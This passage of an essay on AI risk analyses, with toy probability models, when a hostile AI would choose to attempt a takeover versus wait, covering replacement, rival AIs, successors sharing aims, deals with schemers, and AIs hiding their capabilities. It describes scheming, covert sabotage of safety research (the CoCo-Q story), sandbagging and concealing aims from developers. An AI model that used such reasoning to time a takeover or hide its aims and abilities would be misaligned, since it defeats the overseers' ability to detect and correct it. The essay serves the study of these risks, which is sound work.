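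Using some AIs to restrain others makes the second kind of advantage more likely, because a monitor might side with the AI it was watching. But a shared secret is harder to keep. If five AIs each have a 5% chance per year of revealing a plot, the plot has only a 36% chance of staying secret for four years. Each AI would also have to share the gains, and might do better by reporting the others to win people's trust.

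AIs that can't communicate are very unlikely to act at the same time without a common cause. If three AIs each picked a month at random over five years, all three would pick the same month only once in 3,600 times. A war or natural disaster could make them much more likely to act at the same time by weakening everyone's defenses at once. So could the first AI to rebel openly, since others might join in when they saw it succeeding. An AI could therefore wait for another to take the first risk.

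The waiting argument hardly applies to the fourth kind, in which people lose control through many separate attempts over a long time. People would see plenty of warnings, but they might fail to deal with each problem before the next one arose.

### What could an AI lose by waiting?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that gets a reward in every period until people shut it down. The AI can instead accept a one-time loss to seize control, after which nobody can stop it. If the chance of a shutdown and the size of that loss never change, the AI should seize control at once or never, because any reason to do it tomorrow would be a stronger reason to do it today.

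In Saklakov's example, the AI has a 1% chance of being shut down in each period and values each period's reward 1% less than the one before. Cooperating is then worth about 50 periods of reward, while seizing control is worth 99, minus any losses from the attempt. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always works. If a failed attempt meant permanent shutdown, and there were no other losses, the AI would need at least a 51% chance of success to try. An AI with a 5% chance would therefore keep cooperating unless its odds improved.

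Waiting makes sense for an AI only if its odds of taking over improve fast enough to outweigh the risks of waiting. Skeptics point to three such risks.

The first is retraining, since developers keep adjusting models and an adjustment could change an AI's aims. Some pessimists argue that an AI could protect its aims by behaving exactly as its training rewards, because training would then not push them to change. But if many different aims would lead to the same good behavior, training wouldn't hold the original ones in place either. They might drift, much as someone who joins a company planning to reform it may no longer want to after twenty years of promotions.

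An AI that waits risks being replaced, even if its own aims never change. Developers may retire a model within months because they have built a better one. If the successor has different aims, a takeover by the successor may do nothing to further the original AI's aims.

The AI may also face rivals. In a simple model, it starts as the only hostile AI, with a 1% chance of defeating humanity that doubles every year. If humanity loses, all the hostile AIs fight each other with equal odds. If the number of hostile AIs grows by half each year, the first AI's overall chance of winning rises from 1% to almost 6% after six years. If the number triples each year, its chance falls the longer it waits, so it should attack immediately even though it will almost certainly lose.

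Competition also favors quick plans over reliable ones. If the number of hostile AIs doubles every year, a plan that is certain to defeat humanity in four years gives an AI a 6% chance of ending up in control. A plan that is ready in two years but works only half the time gives it a 12.5% chance. This weakens the argument that an AI would wait, because one with rivals might act long before it was nearly certain to succeed.

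The rivals might agree to share power instead of fighting. But each would have to trust the others not to strike first, and no outside authority could enforce the agreement.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) presents a version of *AI 2027* in which two American rivals are only a month behind the leading company. The leading company's AI would prefer to stay hidden, but its developers may detect its aims and shut it down, so it prepares contingency plans. As suspicion grows, it carries them out and allies with a Chinese company's AI. It survives the American government's order to shut it down, but it has to give up secrecy and appeal openly to other governments for support.

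### Two generations or four?

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over if it acts now and a 60% chance if it acts later. Each new generation of models brings a 50% chance that its developers will replace it with a system that has other aims. If it has to wait two generations, its overall chance is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15

This is three times its chance if it acts now. If it has to wait four generations, its chance is 0.5⁴ × 0.6, or about 0.04, slightly lower than if it acts now.

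The next table shows how much the risk of replacement matters. Each figure is the AI's overall chance of taking over if it waits, and waiting is the better choice only if that chance is above 0.05.

| Chance of replacement in each generation | Wait one generation | Wait two | Wait four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

If r is the chance that an AI is replaced while it waits for the next generation, waiting is worthwhile only if it multiplies the AI's chance of success by more than 1/(1 − r). When r is 0.5, the chance of success has to more than double with each generation. A rise from 5% to 60% is a twelvefold increase, which justifies waiting three generations (which requires more than an eightfold increase) but not four (more than sixteenfold).

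People would see far fewer failed takeover attempts if AIs waited. If a hundred such AIs acted now, about 95 would fail and 5 would succeed. If all of them waited two generations, developers would unknowingly replace 75 of them. The other 25 would act, with 15 succeeding and 10 failing, so most of the attempts people saw would be successful. This assumes that each AI's fate is separate, but in reality the first successful takeover would probably determine the outcome for everyone.

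The calculation counts only the chance of success, so it treats a failed attempt as no worse for the AI than replacement. An AI that strongly disliked failure would have more reason to wait, while one that cared only about the next few months would have no reason to wait for years, however good its later odds. An AI may also have better options than attempting a takeover now or waiting, such as trading with people, arguing for its aims or asking for legal rights. These would reveal what it wanted, and if developers responded by training AIs not to make such requests, they might be left with the AIs that hid their aims best.

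### Could a successor finish the job?

An AI doesn't need to survive until the takeover if its successors share its aims. If half of them do, those aims have a 75% chance of lasting through each generation, and a four-generation wait has a 19% chance of success instead of 4%. Waiting would again be much better than acting now.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* tells a story about an AI in this position. (A schemer is an AI that behaves well as part of a plan to gain power.) A company uses the AI, called CoCo-Q, to write its software. CoCo-Q would like to control the future but knows that it is too weak to win. It mostly does what people ask, though it occasionally sabotages safety research. It never attempts a takeover, and a successor takes over instead.

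Redwood Research doubts that an early schemer could count on this. A successor might have similar aims by default, but not if each AI wanted power only for itself, and developers could make similar aims less likely by changing the training data. A successor might reward an earlier AI for its help, but the two could not make an agreement in advance. The early schemer might try to shape its successor's aims, but it would have to do so in secret, and its own developers had failed to give it the aims they intended even while working openly. It would have more influence if the company had put it in charge of much of the training.

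The essay *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* argues that AIs of roughly human ability have little reason to expect their successors to share their aims, so they should try something soon, which would give people a warning. If this is right, developers could make long waits less attractive by deliberately varying their models' training. This might also provoke more early attempts, which would be dangerous but much easier to notice.

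People could try to make the AI's best alternative more attractive instead. Redwood Research suggests offering early scheming AIs payment, through a foundation that would act for them, if they reveal their aims and stop sabotaging safety work. Suppose an AI values the promised payment a fifth as much as a successful takeover, and thinks there is an even chance that people will keep their word. The offer is then worth a tenth as much to it as a successful takeover, so it should accept if it would otherwise have to wait four generations, but refuse if it would have to wait only two. Redwood Research considers lack of trust the main obstacle, since an AI can't sue a company that breaks its promise.

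Pessimists can also reply that the wait might be short. If AI progress is very fast, two generations might take one year instead of four. The risk of replacement in each generation could stay the same, but the AI would have less time to get caught. Suppose there is also a 20% chance each year that people discover its aims. Waiting two generations has a 12% chance of success if it takes one year, but 6% if it takes four. Fast generations help less if the AI is waiting for something slow, such as a robot workforce, because developers could replace it many times before the robots were ready.

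Real AIs may not be as rational as all these calculations assume. Some might attack too early and others might wait too long, especially among the first systems with any chance of success. One answer is that an AI with even a 5% chance of defeating humanity would have to be very good at planning. But it might be good at predicting the world and still be confused about its own aims, or about how much to care about its successors, because developers would have given it much more practice at prediction.

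### Would people notice the tendency first?

Some safety researchers doubt that an AI would go straight from harmless behavior to a secret plan spanning several generations of models. They expect each new model to be only slightly more or less inclined than the last to act covertly or resist changes to its aims. Companies often release new models and give them more freedom, so these researchers think people would see smaller problems in everyday use long before any AI could take over. They would find it strange for a model to want only world domination, identify with models that didn't exist yet, and show no sign of either.

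Tests give this argument some support. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) reported that more capable models schemed more often, though with large differences between tasks. Claude Mythos 5's behavior toward the software maintainer in 2026 was also an early, visible sign of dishonesty.

A pessimist would answer that the signs of scheming might disappear before AIs were able to take over. Suppose that, on a single scale of capability, models start to scheme at 40, can reliably hide it at 60, and could take over at 100. People could study schemers only between 40 and 60, and would have to hope that what they learned still applied at 100. The schemers they caught might also differ from the ones they missed.

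The size of each step between models would matter too. If each generation gained 10 points, at least two models would fall between 40 and 60. If each gained 30, there would be a one in three chance that none would. The gradual-change argument makes early warnings likely unless models jump past that range, but it doesn't show that the warnings would continue, or that developers would fix the problem instead of teaching their models to hide it.

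An AI might also need to hide how capable it was. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs are fairly rare and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their abilities, whatever their aims. A harmless AI that valued continuing its work would have the same reason to hide as a hostile one, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not prove that it was hostile. Mohseni therefore advises against halting an AI because of its capability alone.

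An AI that hid its abilities by performing badly while it waited would be more likely to lose its place to a successor or a rival, because companies usually keep the models that perform best. It could hide only the abilities that would alarm people, but it would then have to guess which ones those were. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that experts disagree about whether people would detect a hostile AI before it was in control.

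### Conditions instead of actions

A patient AI has few hostile steps to carry out, but three conditions must hold until it acts. People must not discover its aims, training must not change those aims unless a successor still has the original ones, and no rival must get too far ahead. The skeptic can multiply the chances of these conditions holding, just as with the steps of a long plan. If each condition has an independent 90% chance of holding through any given year, the chance that all three hold is 73% for one year, 39% for three years and 21% for five. If each yearly chance is 98%, the five-year figure rises to 74%.

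Being able to retry helps a waiting AI less than one carrying out an active plan, because an AI that has lost its original aims won't try to get them back. A hidden copy of the AI could preserve those aims, but making one would be a hostile act that people might detect.

Each time developers retrain a model or replace it with one built differently, they might unknowingly remove a hostile AI that was waiting to act and had not yet done anything wrong. But if the AI needed to wait only a few months, they might not retrain or replace it in time.
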